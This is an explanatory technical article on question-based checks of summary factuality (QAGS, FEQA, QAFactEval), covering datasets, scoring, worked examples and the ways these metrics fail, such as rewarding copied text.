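# Checking a summary's factuality by generating and answering questions: how it works and how it fails

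## What summary factuality means and how a check on it is judged

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer to produce a short version of a document. An extractive system picks sentences from the document and joins them. An abstractive system, usually a neural language model, writes new sentences, which can contain claims that the document does not support. A summary is factually consistent when all its claims agree with the source document. Researchers also call this property faithfulness or summary factuality, though some reserve "factual" for what is true in the world.

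One way to test whether a summary is consistent with its source is to turn the summary into questions. Suppose a summary reports that a fire killed nine people. A program writes the question "How many people did the fire kill?", looks for the answer in the source, finds "four", and records a mismatch. If it finds enough mismatches, it marks the summary as unreliable, and each mismatch points to a particular claim.

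### Consistency, truth and coverage

*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements the source entails, meaning statements that follow from it. The source itself doesn't have to be right. If a newspaper misreports the date of an election, a summary that repeats the wrong date is consistent, while one that corrects it is not. Fact checking differs because it tests a claim against all available knowledge.

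A statement in a real summary can also be true without being consistent with the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. The journalist's summary and one machine summary both give it as 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article.

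Researchers disagree about whether to count such additions as faults. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, count every unsupported statement as an inconsistency because, they argue, most of what summarizers add is wrong. Evidence from 2020 supports the strict view. Annotators working for Maynez and colleagues checked unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search and found that over 90% of the added material was wrong. That figure describes the models of the time, and the case for strictness weakens as models learn more facts. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) took a middle course, labelling the unsupported names and other entities in 800 machine summaries as true or false so that training could treat the two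 differently.

Consistency is also separate from coverage, which is whether a summary includes the important points. A program that copies the first sentence of every article will produce perfectly consistent summaries, but they will often be useless. For this reason, Maynez and colleagues warn that a measure that only compares the summary with its source is easy to game, and they recommend pairing it with a measure of content.

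Inconsistencies fall into two broad types. An intrinsic error combines material from the source wrongly. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football in the source, but Jenny likes playing football in the summary. An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain. In another of the paper's examples, an article describes a magnitude-4.8 earthquake in northern Italy, and the summary adds that it killed at least seven people.

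Papers draw the line between the two types differently. Huang and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source doesn't address it, whereas Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from. The death toll in the earthquake summary comes from outside the source, so it is extrinsic by the second definition. But it also seems to conflict with the article's mention of "no immediate reports of injuries or damage", so it could count as intrinsic by the first. Extrinsic errors were much more common in the one-sentence news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied. Across four models, 17% to 20% of summaries had an intrinsic error and 63% to 72% had an extrinsic one.

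### Why word overlap misses factual errors

For years the standard automatic score for summaries was ROUGE, which dates from 2004. It counts the words, or short runs of words, that a machine summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, show its weakness with the sentences "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and "I am not writing ...", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings.

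If the first sentence is the reference and the second is the machine summary, all seven words of the reference appear among the eight words of the summary. ROUGE-1, which combines the share of each sentence's words that appear in the other, is 0.93 out of 1. ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, is 0.77. An accurate paraphrase, "I am drafting an article while in Vancouver", has a ROUGE-1 of 0.53. The false sentence scores much higher than the true one because ROUGE gives "not" no more weight than any other word.

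A better approach is to have a model judge meaning directly. In an entailment check, a model estimates the probability that a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The source is the premise, the summary is the hypothesis, and the probability of support is the consistency score. Early attempts did poorly. Kryściński and colleagues found that a model trained on standard entailment data scored 51.5% on their test, where guessing gives 50%. Laban and colleagues attributed much of the problem to length, because these models are trained on pairs of single sentences. One model gave a 0.91 probability of support to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support. Laban and colleagues then compared each summary sentence with each source sentence separately and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. The three sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so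 the low score identified the unsupported sentence. This method can give a low score to a summary sentence that correctly merges two source sentences, because neither may support it alone.

### The two news datasets

Most experiments on question-based checks use summaries of articles from two collections. One, CNN/DailyMail, began in 2015 as a reading test for machines. CNN and the Daily Mail print bullet-point highlights beside their online articles. The test's builders hid one name in each bullet and asked a program to fill the gap from the article. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) restored the bullets and joined those from each article into a summary, producing about 312,000 summaries.

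XSum, short for "extreme summarization", comes from Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*. They collected 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each opens with an introductory sentence, usually by the article's author. That sentence became the summary and the rest of the article became the source. Narayan and colleagues also measured how much of the wording in the human-written summaries is new:

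| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Summary words not in the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Two-word sequences not in the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| Three-word sequences not in the article | 72% | 72% | 96% |

CNN/DailyMail summaries are closer to their sources. The human-written ones are still far from copies, but machine-written ones often copy the article. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) examined a 2017 model that can copy words from its input. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, the model copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article and took another 34% as an unbroken stretch of an article sentence. Only 7% of its three-word sequences did not appear in the article. When trained on XSum, the same type of model copied no sentences in either way, and 91% of its three-word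 sequences were new.

Rewording introduces errors. Durmus and colleagues excluded sentences copied directly from the source and asked people to judge the remaining sentences from this model. On average, 70% of annotators called a CNN/DailyMail sentence faithful, compared with 40% for XSum. Conflicts with the source were more common among models trained on CNN/DailyMail, and invented material was more common among those trained on XSum.

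The inventions come partly from XSum itself. XSum removes an article's opening sentence and uses it as the summary, but that sentence often holds details, such as a person's first name, that the rest of the article never repeats. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in 77% of these journalist-written summaries, so a model trained on XSum learns to add things. Wang and colleagues put the journalist's sentence back at the top of the article before anyone judged the machine summary, while other researchers left it out. The same machine summary can therefore count as consistent in one XSum experiment and inconsistent in another.

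### How researchers score a check

Researchers test a check by comparing its scores with human judgements. Wang and colleagues used a typical procedure. For each summary, three paid workers read the article and marked each summary sentence as consistent with the article or not. The majority vote decided each sentence's label, and the summary's human score was the share of its sentences labelled consistent.

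The usual measure is then correlation, which runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect opposition). Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely their rankings of the summaries match. Some papers multiply the figures by 100. Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-2 had a Pearson correlation with their workers' scores of 0.18 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.09 on XSum, so a reader can learn almost nothing about consistency from ROUGE. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.43 for an entailment check. These correlations are calculated across individual summaries. A correlation between the average scores of whole systems can help in choosing a summarizer, but it does not show that the check can find the bad summaries.

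Many users want a verdict instead of a score: pass this summary or reject it. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, because the mix of good and bad summaries varies so much. Across the six datasets that Laban and colleagues put together, the share of consistent summaries ran from under 7% to over 90%. They therefore used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

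TP is the number of consistent summaries that the check passes, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of inconsistent summaries that it rejects, and FP is the number it wrongly passes. The formula averages the check's accuracy on consistent summaries with its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a worthless check that passes everything has a plain accuracy of 90%. A useful check that passes 81 of the 90 consistent summaries and rejects 6 of the 10 inconsistent ones has a lower plain accuracy, 87%. But the useful check has a balanced accuracy of (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%, while the worthless one gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as a coin toss.

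To give a verdict, a check also needs a threshold, the score below which it rejects a summary. Laban and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it. Someone applying a check to a new kind of document may have no labelled examples to set the threshold with, and will probably get somewhat lower accuracy than the published figure.

Both ways of judging a check rely on human labels, and annotators often disagree. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. They got 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowd workers, found the labels too unreliable to use, and labelled their test summaries themselves. Some disagreement comes from summaries that make no sense. Workers in a pilot study by Durmus and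 colleagues could not agree on whether a sentence in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 was faithful to its source, so the researchers began asking first whether a sentence made sense. Noisy labels limit the correlation that any check can reach, and the limit is lower on XSum, so a weak result there partly reflects disagreement among the annotators.

### From comprehension tests to generated questions

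Testing a summary with questions predates these models. In *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992) tested how well people understood a text after reading either the original or a condensed version. The two groups did equally well.

In 1998 the US government ran a large evaluation of summarizers called TIPSTER SUMMAC (no relation to the 2021 benchmark of Laban and colleagues). *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes its question-answering task. Three evaluators each took a topic and wrote questions that any relevant document should answer. For computer break-ins, the questions included who the hacker was and how the hacker got in. The evaluators marked the answers in 30 source documents per topic and checked whether each summary contained them, giving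 half credit for an answer that lacked context. A simple program also scored the summaries by measuring their overlap with the marked answers. Its scores had a correlation above 0.97 with the human scores, which suggested that programs could replace people in scoring the summaries.

Writing the questions was harder to automate. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation*, proposed asking many questions about two texts and comparing which ones could be answered from each. Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing names from the reference summary. "Arsenal beat Burnley 1-0" becomes "____ beat Burnley 1-0", and a question-answering model tries to fill the gap using only the machine summary. The score is the percentage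 of gaps filled correctly. The method is limited by its need for names. One set of news summaries averaged less than one name per summary, so Eyal and colleagues reported results only for the topic of investigations and trials, where the average was above three. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, made the blanks from the source article, which removed the need for a reference summary.

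All these methods mainly measure coverage. They check whether a summary contains what it should, so an invented death toll lowers the score little or not at all. Two metrics from 2020, QAGS (Wang and colleagues) and FEQA (Durmus and colleagues), reverse the direction. They take their questions from the summary and look for the answers in the source, where an invented death toll should have no match. Both also replace the blanks with full questions written by a trained model.

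Maynez and colleagues tried the same reversal that year with their own models, but on XSum their question-based score had a Spearman correlation of only 0.04 with human judgements of faithfulness, well below even ROUGE. They suspected that errors accumulated from step to step. The question-generation model had been trained on human-written text but was now given flawed machine summaries. It copied invented details into its questions, and the answering model sometimes found the expected answer in the source anyway.

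## Running the check from start to finish: QAGS and FEQA

QAGS (Question Answering and Generation for Summarization, pronounced "kags") and FEQA (Faithfulness Evaluation with Question Answering) came out at the same conference in July 2020. Two teams developed them, but the procedures are nearly the same. Both average the matches between answers to get a score from 0 to 1, and QAGS also discards bad questions.

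### Writing the questions

An answer span is a word or phrase in the summary that serves as the expected answer to a question. Both metrics use noun phrases and named entities, such as people, places, organizations and dates. QAGS takes ten spans per summary, choosing at random if it finds more than ten and repeating some if it finds fewer. FEQA goes through a summary one sentence at a time and masks the entities and noun phrases in each.

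A question generation (QG) model then writes a question for each span. Both teams started with BART, a general-purpose language model from 2019, and trained it further on example questions. Wang and colleagues used NewsQA, a collection of CNN articles with questions written by crowd workers. During training, the model received an article and an answer and learned to produce the worker's question. When QAGS scores a summary, it gives the model the summary instead of an article.

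Durmus and colleagues trained a model on QA2D, which pairs questions with statements that answer them, to turn a statement with one marked phrase into a question. Given "Sally was born in 1958", with "1958" marked, it should write "When was Sally born?" This mostly means rearranging the sentence, so Durmus and colleagues expected the model to work on any subject. A model trained on NewsQA words its questions more freely, so it can more easily ask about something the summary doesn't quite say.

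FEQA generates one question per span, while QAGS generates ten, so ten spans yield 100 candidate questions. QAGS uses beam search, which builds several versions of a sentence at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing words partly at random, which produced more varied questions, but many were ungrammatical.

QAGS then removes exact duplicates and questions of fewer than three words from the candidates. It also applies a round-trip filter, in which a question answering (QA) model tries to answer each question from the summary. QAGS drops the question if the model gives no answer or one that differs from the expected answer. (The paper's appendix describes a looser filter that drops only the questions with no answer.) QAGS then keeps the 20 remaining questions to which the QG model assigns the highest probability. If fewer than 20 remain,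 it uses random sampling to reach 20.

### Answering, comparing and averaging

To answer the questions, both metrics use versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. These versions were trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and are extractive, meaning they answer by copying a stretch of the given text. SQuAD's second version includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, so a model trained on it can also output "unanswerable". Wang and colleagues found this useful because a question about an invented detail should have no answer in the article. Durmus and colleagues tried models trained on each version and counted "unanswerable" as a wrong answer. Their released code uses a model trained on the first version, so it always gives an answer.

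The comparison counts the words that two answers share:

F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in one answer + words in the other)

Identical answers score 1 and answers with no words in common score 0. "Friday" and "Friday afternoon" share one word and contain three words in total, so they score (2 × 1)/3, or 0.67. If one answer is "unanswerable" and the other is not, the score is 0.

The QAGS score is the average over all K questions, where K is normally 20:

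QAGS score = (1/K) × [F1 for question 1 + F1 for question 2 + … + F1 for question K]

In each term, F1 compares the model's answer from the source with its answer from the summary. Wang and colleagues present this average as a practical stand-in for a more general definition. Call the source X, the summary Y, a question Q and an answer A. The factual consistency of Y is then

E[ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

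Here p(Q | Y) is the probability of each possible question given the summary. p(A | Q, X) is the probability of each possible answer when the model reads the source, and p(A | Q, Y) is the probability when it reads the summary. D measures how similar those two sets of probabilities are, and E is the average over all possible questions, weighted by their probability. The definition therefore measures how similar the answers from the two texts are, on average, for questions based on the summary.

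Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are far too many possible questions. QAGS replaces each set of answer probabilities with the single most probable answer and uses F1 for D. It also replaces the average over all questions with an average over 20 likely ones. A random sample of questions would represent the whole range better, but the estimate would vary widely unless the sample was large. Wang and colleagues preferred to use a few high-quality questions and accept some bias. If none of the 20 questions covers a claim in the summary, that claim doesn't affect the score.

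### Where the two metrics differ

| | QAGS | FEQA |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A whole summary | One summary sentence |
| Training data for questions | NewsQA | QA2D |
| Filter | Duplicates, very short questions, round-trip filter | None described |
| Texts used for answering | Source and summary | Source only |
| Source answer compared with | The model's answer from the summary | The original answer span |

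FEQA makes each question by masking a span of the summary, and that span is the summary's answer, so the QA model doesn't need to read the summary. Durmus and colleagues tested one sentence which said that Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return for a football match. FEQA masked "Dean Marney" and produced the clumsy question "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" The article named Ross Wallace and Steven Reid, and the QA model answered "Ross Wallace". This answer shares no words with "Dean Marney", so the question scored 0 and exposed the error.

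QAGS answers each question from both texts, which can cancel out a model's habits. If the span is "six matches" but the model tends to answer just "six", it will probably do so for both texts, and QAGS will score a perfect match where FEQA gives 0.67. In practice, the round-trip filter makes the two designs more alike by removing questions where the model's answer from the summary differs from the span. But mistakes can also cancel out, as in the example Wang and colleagues use to introduce QAGS.

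### A worked example from rugby

The article reports that the rugby league team Leeds beat Castleford, nicknamed the Tigers, 26–12. Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin, where players serve a temporary suspension, for the first time in his career. Leeds extended their unbeaten run against Castleford to six matches. The article mentions Kevin Sinfield only in connection with his coming retirement.

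The machine summary credits Sinfield with the try. It also has Hall "sent to Leeds Rhino" for the first time, having lost the sin-bin. Its remaining sentence is garbled but gives the length of the unbeaten run correctly. QAGS asks three questions in this example:

| Question | Answer from article | Answer from summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Joel Moon | Kevin Sinfield | 0 |
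| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Unanswerable | Ryan Hall | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

The summary's score is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33.

The question about Hall repeats the summary's mistake, so this is an inherited error. QAGS catches it only because the QA model can return no answer. The article has a sentence with almost the same wording about Hall being sent to the sin-bin, and a model that always had to answer would probably pick "Ryan Hall" from it. The question would then score 1.

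The question about matches won should have no answer in either text, because an unbeaten run can include draws and neither the article nor the summary gives the number of wins. The QG model equated "unbeaten" with "won", and the QA model made the same error on both texts. The round-trip filter can't remove the question, because the QA model recovers the expected answer from the summary.

The misreading does little harm here because the summary has the right number. But suppose the summary had claimed that Leeds won six matches in a row, which the article doesn't support. QAGS could generate the same question, get "six matches" from both texts and give the false claim a perfect score. FEQA would have the same problem, because the article's "six matches" would match the masked span.

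### How well the scores matched human judgement

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 of XSum articles, each set from a single summarization system. On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.545 with their workers' scores. BLEU-1, a word-overlap measure, was the next best automatic score at 0.297. On XSum, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.175, compared with 0.132 for ROUGE-1.

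With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for QAGS's correlation with human scores runs from about 0.45 to 0.63 on CNN/DailyMail and from about 0.05 to 0.30 on XSum. QAGS was clearly useful on CNN/DailyMail, where it accounted for about 30% of the variation in human scores. On XSum it accounted for about 3%, and its lead over ROUGE-1 could easily be due to chance.

QAGS and the workers both received each article with its opening sentence restored, which also helped the XSum result. XSum is distributed without those sentences, so anyone who runs QAGS on the distributed articles should expect many more unanswerable questions, including some about true details.

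Wang and colleagues suggest that QAGS did well on CNN/DailyMail because systems trained on that dataset often fuse two article sentences into one false statement. The rugby summary may be an example, since it attaches Sinfield's name to Moon's try. The names and phrases all appear in the article, but a question about how they are related has different answers in the article and the summary.

They also ran a ranking test on 373 sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles. Each came with two machine-written summary sentences, one consistent with it and one not, and a check had to score the consistent one higher. QAGS did this for 72.1% of the pairs, two standard entailment models for 64.1% and 67.6%, and FactCC, a checker that Kryściński and colleagues had trained to find factual errors, for 70.0%. QAGS ranked just eight more pairs correctly than FactCC, but it did so without training on examples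 of factual errors.

Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA on individual summary sentences, 748 from CNN/DailyMail and 286 from XSum. The Pearson correlation between its scores and the share of annotators who called each sentence faithful was 0.320 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.263 on XSum. The correlations for ROUGE-2, the strongest word-overlap measure, were 0.133 and −0.058, even though Durmus and colleagues computed it against the source instead of a reference summary. The correlations for an entailment model were 0.028 and −0.056. On XSum, only FEQA's correlation was statistically significant.

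The figures for QAGS and FEQA aren't comparable, although FEQA looks weaker on CNN/DailyMail and stronger on XSum. FEQA's test mixed sentences from several summarization systems of very different quality, which gives a check larger differences to detect. Durmus and colleagues also removed nonsensical sentences before asking about faithfulness. Wang and colleagues told their workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, but questions about facts aren't designed to detect bad grammar. The two teams also treated copied sentences differently, and copying strongly affects this kind of check.

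### Why copying the source earns a perfect score

Suppose a "summary" is the whole article. QAGS then answers each question twice from the same text, and the QA model gives the same answer both times. Every F1 is 1, so the score is 1, even if the answers are wrong or the questions make no sense. FEQA's score is also close to 1 but can be lower, because the model still has to recover each masked span from the article.

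A summary made of a few copied sentences also scores well, because the article contains the same wording and the QA model can easily find the answers there. For this reason, Wang and colleagues expected purely extractive systems to get nearly perfect scores. Those scores would mostly be accurate, since copied sentences rarely conflict with their source, but they would not measure how much of the article the summary covers.

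Copying also affects how to interpret the correlation of 0.545. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail copy a great deal, and Wang and colleagues told their workers to mark copied sentences as consistent. A check can therefore agree with the workers fairly often just by scoring copied text higher than reworded text. Durmus and colleagues excluded copied sentences from their test, which may partly explain why FEQA's figure is lower.

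Later studies support this concern. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found a strong relationship between how much a system copies and how faithful its output is. It proposed comparing each system with control models that copy about as much, so that a system gets no credit for faithfulness gained just by copying more.

The summaries that Wang and colleagues labelled became a standard benchmark, and results on it also point to copying. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022) found that BARTScore, which uses the probability BART assigns to the summary given the article, did best on the CNN/DailyMail part and poorly on the XSum part. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports Pearson correlations for BARTScore of 0.735 on the CNN/DailyMail part and 0.184 on the XSum part. For BERTScore, which uses BERT to measure the similarity of two texts, it reports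 0.576 on the CNN/DailyMail part. That is higher than QAGS's 0.545, although Wang and colleagues had measured only 0.276 for BERTScore. The benchmark's files contain articles and machine summaries but no reference summaries, so the later figure probably comes from comparing each summary with its article. If so, a plain measure of similarity to the article does as well as QAGS on this data.

XSum summaries copy little from their articles, so a metric gains little there by rewarding copying, and newer methods have improved on QAGS far more on these summaries. In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade each summary, and its grades reached a correlation of 0.558 on the XSum part. Researchers have kept using the labelled summaries longer than the 2020 models, but they don't always score them the same way. Wang and colleagues gave a summary with two consistent sentences out of three a human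 score of 0.67, while *GraphEval* (2024) counts it as inconsistent because one sentence is inconsistent. *Ask, Don't Judge* (2026) tests a language model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and reports especially strong results on this benchmark.

### Changing one part at a time

Wang and colleagues also varied the parts of QAGS to see how much each mattered. The number of questions had the largest effect:

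| Questions per summary | Correlation on CNN/DailyMail | Correlation on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.416 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.579 | 0.177 |

On CNN/DailyMail, going from 10 to 20 questions helped a great deal, but going from 20 to 50 helped only a little. All the questions come from the same ten spans, and many differ by only a few words, which limits how much extra questions add. An XSum summary is a single sentence and may not even contain ten different spans, so asking more questions about it gains almost nothing.

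The quality of the QG model mattered somewhat on CNN/DailyMail, where the correlation fell from 0.545 to 0.479 with the weakest model, but there was no clear trend on XSum. Training the QG model on SQuAD's Wikipedia questions instead of questions about CNN articles lowered the correlations to 0.515 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.153 on XSum. These losses are small, but Wikipedia and CNN are both edited prose for general readers, so contracts or medical notes would be a harder test.

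When Wang and colleagues required answers to match exactly instead of giving partial credit, the correlation fell to 0.460 on CNN/DailyMail and rose slightly, to 0.181, on XSum.

The result for the QA model is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of BERT whose F1 scores on SQuAD were 76, 82 and 84 out of 100. The correlations on CNN/DailyMail were 0.552, 0.545 and 0.514, so the best model on SQuAD gave the worst result. On XSum, the model with the lowest SQuAD score gave the highest correlation, 0.207. Wang and colleagues conclude that QAGS is fairly robust to the quality of its QA model. Alternatively, SQuAD scores may poorly predict how well a model answers machine-written questions about news. Wang and colleagues' own reading of the answers favours this second explanation.

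### What the questions and answers looked like

A person can see where a QAGS score came from by reading the questions and answers behind it. Wang and colleagues give an example based on an article about a 2019 attack in London. According to the article, a man named Usman Khan stabbed people at Fishmongers' Hall on a Friday, and a bystander sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary names the attacker as Faisal Khan, moves the attack to a Cambridge University building and describes the fire extinguisher as the attacker's second weapon.

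QAGS generated questions about the name, place, day and weapons, and the answers revealed all three errors, but the scoring was still generous. "Usman Khan" and "Faisal Khan" score 0.5 under F1 because they share a surname. The day scores 0.67 because the article's answer was "Friday" and the summary's was "Friday afternoon". The weapons get partial credit for the shared word "knife", and only the place scores 0. The average over the four questions is about 0.4.

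Their other example is a largely accurate summary about archaeologists using DNA samples to study ancient Egyptian ibis birds. When asked what the archaeologists had used, the QA model answered "hatchery structures" from the article, but it correctly answered "DNA samples" when the question was worded slightly differently. It found no answer in the article to a question about who had used the samples. When asked where the birds were found, it answered "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, which are both correct but share no words. Only one of the four questions scored above zero, and the average was 0.25. On these questions, this largely accurate summary scores lower than the one that got the attacker's name, the place and the weapons wrong.

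To find out how common such failures were, Wang and colleagues manually checked 400 questions about XSum summaries, along with the answers from the summary and the article. Most of the questions were sound, though 8.75% were nonsensical and another 3% made sense but had no answer in the summary. A further 8.25% had no answer in the article, usually because the summary had invented something, which is the kind of error the check is meant to detect.

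The answers were much worse, mostly because the QA model answered wrongly from the article in 32.5% of cases, compared with 1.75% from the summary. The article is longer and worded differently, so answers are harder to find in it. The round-trip filter also lowers the error rate for the summary, because it removes questions that the model fails to answer from the summary. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but worded too differently for F1 to match them. A wrong answer from the article usually produces a mismatch even when the summary is correct. Because there were so many false alarms, a low score on XSum was weak evidence of an error.

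Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's question-answer pairs and found a similar pattern. About 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and suited the masked span. The QA model behaved correctly on 78% of the pairs, answering correctly when the sentence was faithful and giving a wrong answer or "unanswerable" when it was not. In most of its failures (14% of the pairs), it either answered a question that had no answer in the article or missed an answer that was there. It also made more mistakes on long articles. In 16% of cases, correct answers lost F1 points because the wording differed. If the summary has "Donald Trump" and the model finds "the President of the United States Donald Trump" in the article, the F1 score is at most 0.5.

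## Choosing what to ask about and how to word the question

QAGS and FEQA use different question generators, filters and test data, so comparing their results can't show which choices matter. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) took a version of the check that worked well and changed one part at a time. The best combination became a new metric, also called QAFactEval.

They ran these trials on the validation summaries of the SummaC benchmark, six labelled datasets that Laban and colleagues had put together, and saved the test summaries for a final comparison with rival methods. In each dataset, they set the threshold on a random 80% of the validation summaries and measured balanced accuracy on the other 20%. The best combination averaged 77.5% across the six datasets.

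A gap of one or two points in these results could easily be luck, though a gap of ten probably isn't. One of the datasets, SummEval, has 850 validation summaries, about 9% of them inconsistent, so the 20% sample contains only about 16 inconsistent summaries. Changing one verdict among those 16 moves the six-dataset average by about half a percentage point. Fabbri and colleagues also didn't try every combination, which would have taken a lot of computation, so a part that did badly here might do better when combined with different parts.

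### Which phrases to pick

One of their example summaries concerns a football pundit: "Paul Merson is not happy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad". The sentence ends with "last week". Fabbri and colleagues compared three ways of picking answer spans, plus a combination of all three. The simplest uses only named entities. A noun-phrase chunk is a noun with the words attached in front of it, such as "the England squad". A longest noun phrase also takes in everything that depends on the noun, including what comes after it. By these definitions, the methods should pick roughly the following spans, though parsers differ on details such as whether "last week" counts as a chunk:

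| Method | Spans in the Merson sentence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noun-phrase chunks | Paul Merson; Andros Townsend's call-up; the England squad | 77.5% |
| Longest noun phrases | Paul Merson; Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad last week | 75.7% |
| All three methods together | All the spans in this table | 75.7% |
| Named entities only | Paul Merson; Andros Townsend; England; last week | 66.4% |

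Using only named entities lowered the score by 11 points, probably because it produced too few questions. This method found about three spans per summary on average, while each of the others found more than ten. The Merson sentence has more names than most, but no named entity in it covers the call-up, which is what Merson objects to.

Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2021), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, measured how much of a summary's content each kind of span covers. One of them wrote 801 questions by hand, covering every span that the three methods picked in 20 human-written summaries, and matched them to the facts that annotators had marked in those summaries. Named entities gave 11.7 questions per summary and covered 57% of the facts. Longest noun phrases gave 17.3 questions and covered 77%, and chunks gave 28.8 and covered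 91%. About four in five questions matched a marked fact with each method, so chunks probably covered more facts because they produced more questions. The study was about coverage, but the result also matters for checking consistency, because an error will be missed if no question covers the fact it affects.

More spans don't always help, though. Combining all three methods gave slightly lower accuracy than using chunks alone, possibly because the spans overlap. "Andros Townsend" and "Andros Townsend's call-up" lead to similar questions, so one claim can count twice in the average. The gap is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

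Using whole chunks as answers can also miss errors within a chunk. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, a sentence reports the arrest of "a Turkish novelist". The whole phrase is the answer, so the question is who was arrested, and no question covers the novelist's nationality. If the source described a Greek novelist, the two answers would still share the word "novelist" and earn partial credit under F1.

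### Why long, clumsy questions worked better

Fabbri and colleagues tested five question-generation models. Two were versions of BART, the model that generates questions in QAGS and FEQA. The other three were versions of T5, another general-purpose language model. One of these, MixQG, was trained on nine question collections and had outperformed other question-generation models on several tasks.

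| Question writer | Training questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | QA2D | 77.5% |
| MixQG-base | Nine collections | 75.1% |
| MixQG-large | Nine collections | 74.9% |
| BART-large | SQuAD | 74.3% |
| T5-base | SQuAD | 67.0% |

The training questions seem to matter more than the size of the model. The two sizes of MixQG did equally well, while BART scored about three points lower when trained on SQuAD instead of QA2D. The BART model trained on QA2D mostly rearranges the summary's words, as FEQA's model does. Its questions averaged about 17 words, compared with about 10 for the other models. Only about 20% of the words in its questions were absent from the summary, compared with about 47% for T5-base, the worst performer.

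The Merson summary shows how copying can help. For the span "Andros Townsend's call-up", two of the models wrote these questions:

| | Long question | Short question |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | BART-large, trained on QA2D | MixQG-large |
| Question | What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week? | What is Paul Merson not happy with? |
| Answer from the article | Townsend's call-up | he shouldn't have been in the squad |
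| Match with the span (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The long question is ungrammatical but easy to answer, because it repeats the end of a line in the article. That line is about someone who "criticised Townsend's call-up to the England squad last week", and the QA model only has to find it and copy out the missing phrase.

The short question reads better but is harder to answer. The article describes an ongoing dispute between the two men, so the model has to work out which of Merson's complaints the question is about. Its answer is reasonable but doesn't match the expected one, so a true claim gets a low score.

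A question generator can't easily avoid this problem, because it is given only the summary. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) gives the example of a summary that correctly reports heavy rain in Cambridgeshire and mentions no other place. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several in the source. A QA model could fairly answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" from the source, which would make Cambridgeshire look like an error. A better QA model wouldn't solve this, since both answers are correct.

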